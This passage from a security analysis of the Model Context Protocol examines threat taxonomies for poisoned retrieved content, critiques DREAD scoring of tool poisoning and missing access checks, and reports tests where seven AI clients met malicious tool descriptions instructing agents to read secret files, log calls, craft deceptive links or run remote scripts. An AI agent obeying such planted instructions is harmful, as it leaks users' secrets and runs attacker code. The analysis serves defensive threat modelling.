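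The usual defences against tampering don't address this. A digital signature on the ticket would confirm only that it contains exactly what the competitor wrote. The NSA recommends signing MCP messages, which would reveal changes made on the way to the client, but a message containing the competitor's lie would still have a valid signature.

In the list by Huang and colleagues, the false ticket could go under "data integrity issues", meaning altered or inconsistent data that leads to wrong outcomes, or "overreliance", meaning blind trust in a model's output. They label both as tampering, though overreliance doesn't require any. Shen and colleagues and the Coalition for Secure AI define content poisoning as hidden instructions, which excludes a lie that contains no instructions. The Coalition excludes misinformation "unrelated to security", so it is unclear whether a competitor's deliberate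 falsehood would count.

Gaire and colleagues come closest to covering the competitor's ticket with a category called epistemic integrity, for errors that arise when a model relies on poor or incomplete material. But they mean accidents, such as a document that loses its meaning when software splits it into chunks. Their category for hostile material covers hidden instructions. The ticket fits neither category well, because it has a hostile author but does harm in the same way as an accidental retrieval error.

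The proposed remedy, which suits both cases, is for future versions of the protocol to require every retrieved resource to carry information about the authority of its source, how the server cut it into chunks, and its date. Until then, an operator using STRIDE could also ask who can write text that a model will treat as evidence, and what would happen if that text were false.

### What a DREAD score measures

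DREAD rates a threat on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then adds up the ratings. Reproducibility is how reliably an attacker can repeat the attack, exploitability is how little skill or equipment it takes, and discoverability is how easily someone could find the weakness. In the 57-threat analysis, each rating goes up to 10. A total of 40 or more is critical, 25 to 39 is high, 11 to 24 is medium, and below 11 is low.

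Two rows in the journal version show how the sum works, with the ratings in the order given above:

- Insufficient access control to data: 10 + 0 + 5 + 10 + 0 = 25
- Tool poisoning: 10 + 7.5 + 9 + 10 + 10 = 46.5

Tool poisoning here means hostile instructions in a tool's description or other metadata. The two threats have the same ratings for damage and affected users. Their scores differ by 21.5 points, of which 10 come from discoverability, 7.5 from reproducibility and 4 from exploitability.

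A threat model can reasonably count discoverability, because attackers have to find a weakness before they can use it, and a team with little time may sensibly start with well-known ones. But if outsiders can't easily find a flaw, its owner may also miss it. Asana took about a month to discover that its new server could show customers each other's data. A missing permission check on a retrieval server is also easy to look for, since a caller only has to try `fetch` with an identifier from another account. Without discoverability, the scores would be 25 and 36.5 out of 40, and the gap would shrink by almost half.

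The zero for reproducibility is harder to defend. If a server has no permission check, the attack works nearly every time, as it did in Arceo and Narsing's probes. The scale also assigns a discoverability of 5 to flaws that open requests can reveal. Using that value and raising reproducibility to 10 would lift the access control score from 25 to 40, which would make it critical.

The damage rating, by contrast, is too high by the scale's own definitions. A 10 means destroyed data or a system that stops working, and neither `search` nor `fetch` can destroy anything. The scale rates information disclosure at 5, which would bring the corrected total down to 35. That is too low for retrieval servers, because disclosure is the main harm their callers can do. The scale rates it below the compromise of non-sensitive personal data, which gets an 8, and has no level for sensitive data.

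An attack's score also depends on how the analyst classifies it. The GitHub demonstration scores 50 as prompt injection, 36 as resource content poisoning and 18.5 as cross-repository data theft. The data theft rating is based on the attacker needing advanced programming and networking skills, but Invariant Labs used an issue written in ordinary language. Cross-tenant exposure scores 15, partly because it is rated as affecting individual users, although Asana's flaw affected roughly 1,000 customers.

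In the journal version, the researchers acknowledge that their scores are subjective and may reflect their biases. They tried to limit this by drawing on an existing list of 25 MCP vulnerabilities, but that only replaces some of their own judgement with that of whoever wrote the list.

The support company shouldn't set its priorities by these totals. It writes its own tool descriptions, so it can mostly prevent tool poisoning by controlling who may change them, while a missing permission check could expose every customer's tickets. The maker of a host that connects to thousands of unfamiliar servers has good reason to rank tool poisoning higher. Both would do better to rank threats by the damage an attack could do to them and whether they can prevent it, and use discoverability only to choose between otherwise similar threats.

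### Tests of seven clients

Huang and colleagues also chose to test tool poisoning because of its high score. In November 2025 they connected seven clients to a malicious server and tried four attacks. The server's tool descriptions contained instructions for the agent to read secret files and pass on their contents, record the user's other tool calls, create a deceptive link, or download and run a script.

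Cursor failed all four tests. The researchers consider Claude Desktop and Cline, a coding assistant, the safest of the seven clients and recommend them for sensitive work. But Cline ran the remote script, and Claude Desktop was only partly protected against the logging attack, because a user could still be led to call the logging tool. Five of the seven accepted tool descriptions without checking them, and the other two checked them only partially.

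Every client except Gemini CLI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the different outcomes show that the software around a model can change whether an attack works. Huang and colleagues also write that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their tests can't establish that because they hardly varied the model. Shaikh and Montaruli varied both the model and the agent framework, and found that the model mattered far more. The two results can both be right, because agent frameworks lack the built-in permissions and approval screens of finished products.

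These tests show little about how a client would handle the support company's hostile ticket, because a client that rejects suspicious tool descriptions when a user adds a server could still pass every search result to the model unchecked.

### Who has to make a server secure

The documents also differ on how much the protocol requires. The NSA writes that the Model Context Protocol specification makes authorization optional and leaves audit rules to implementers. Both statements were accurate in May, and authorization is still optional. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) reports a study by Zhou and colleagues that found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication. Some of those servers presumably lack authentication on purpose because they offer public data.

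The NSA recommends that audit logs record the exact arguments of each call, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the result. The support company could then check whether an agent received a particular version of a ticket. Parts of the guidance are out of date. The NSA worked from the November 2025 revision and warns about stolen session identifiers, but the protocol no longer has sessions.

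Syed's stronger claim, that the specification defines no normative (binding) security requirements, is wrong if taken literally. Under the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification, servers "must" validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Binding rules on checking tokens date from June 2025, a year before the draft.

Syed's complaint is fairer as a criticism of how vague those duties are. The specification requires "proper" access controls and clean outputs but defines neither, so an auditor would struggle to prove that a server had broken either rule. The Coalition for Secure AI makes the complaint more precisely by pointing out that the protocol sets no quotas for calls.

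The draft's own rules are easier to test. For example, an auditor could check whether a server follows redirects by default, which the draft advises against. But detailed rules can go out of date quickly. The draft forbids servers from processing tool calls before the opening handshake is complete. The July revision removed that handshake, as Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* explains, so the rule no longer applies to servers that follow the current protocol.

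The specification requires servers to control access but makes authorization, the protocol's standard login framework, optional. An operator can control access in some other way, or decide that public documents need no control. Operators must therefore judge what their data requires, and one that judges badly can still claim to comply.

That responsibility has grown since the NSA wrote its guidance. Akamai says the July revision removes session hijacking and weak authentication methods, but warns that applications must now manage information between calls themselves. Maxim Zavodchik of Akamai told SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries are "now entirely dependent on how developers implement them".

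The specification also places stricter security duties on servers than on clients. The security checklist on its tools page gives servers four binding duties, while clients only "should" ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show them what is about to be sent. The page also requires clients to distrust tool annotations, which are a server's notes on how its tools behave, unless they trust the server, but that rule doesn't cover the text of a ticket. This division suits the external-client threat, because the support company can identify its callers, check their permissions and count their requests. It suits the returned-content threat much less well, because the company has to sanitise a ticket without knowing what the user asked for. The host has that information and can block the next tool call, but the checklist gives it only recommendations.
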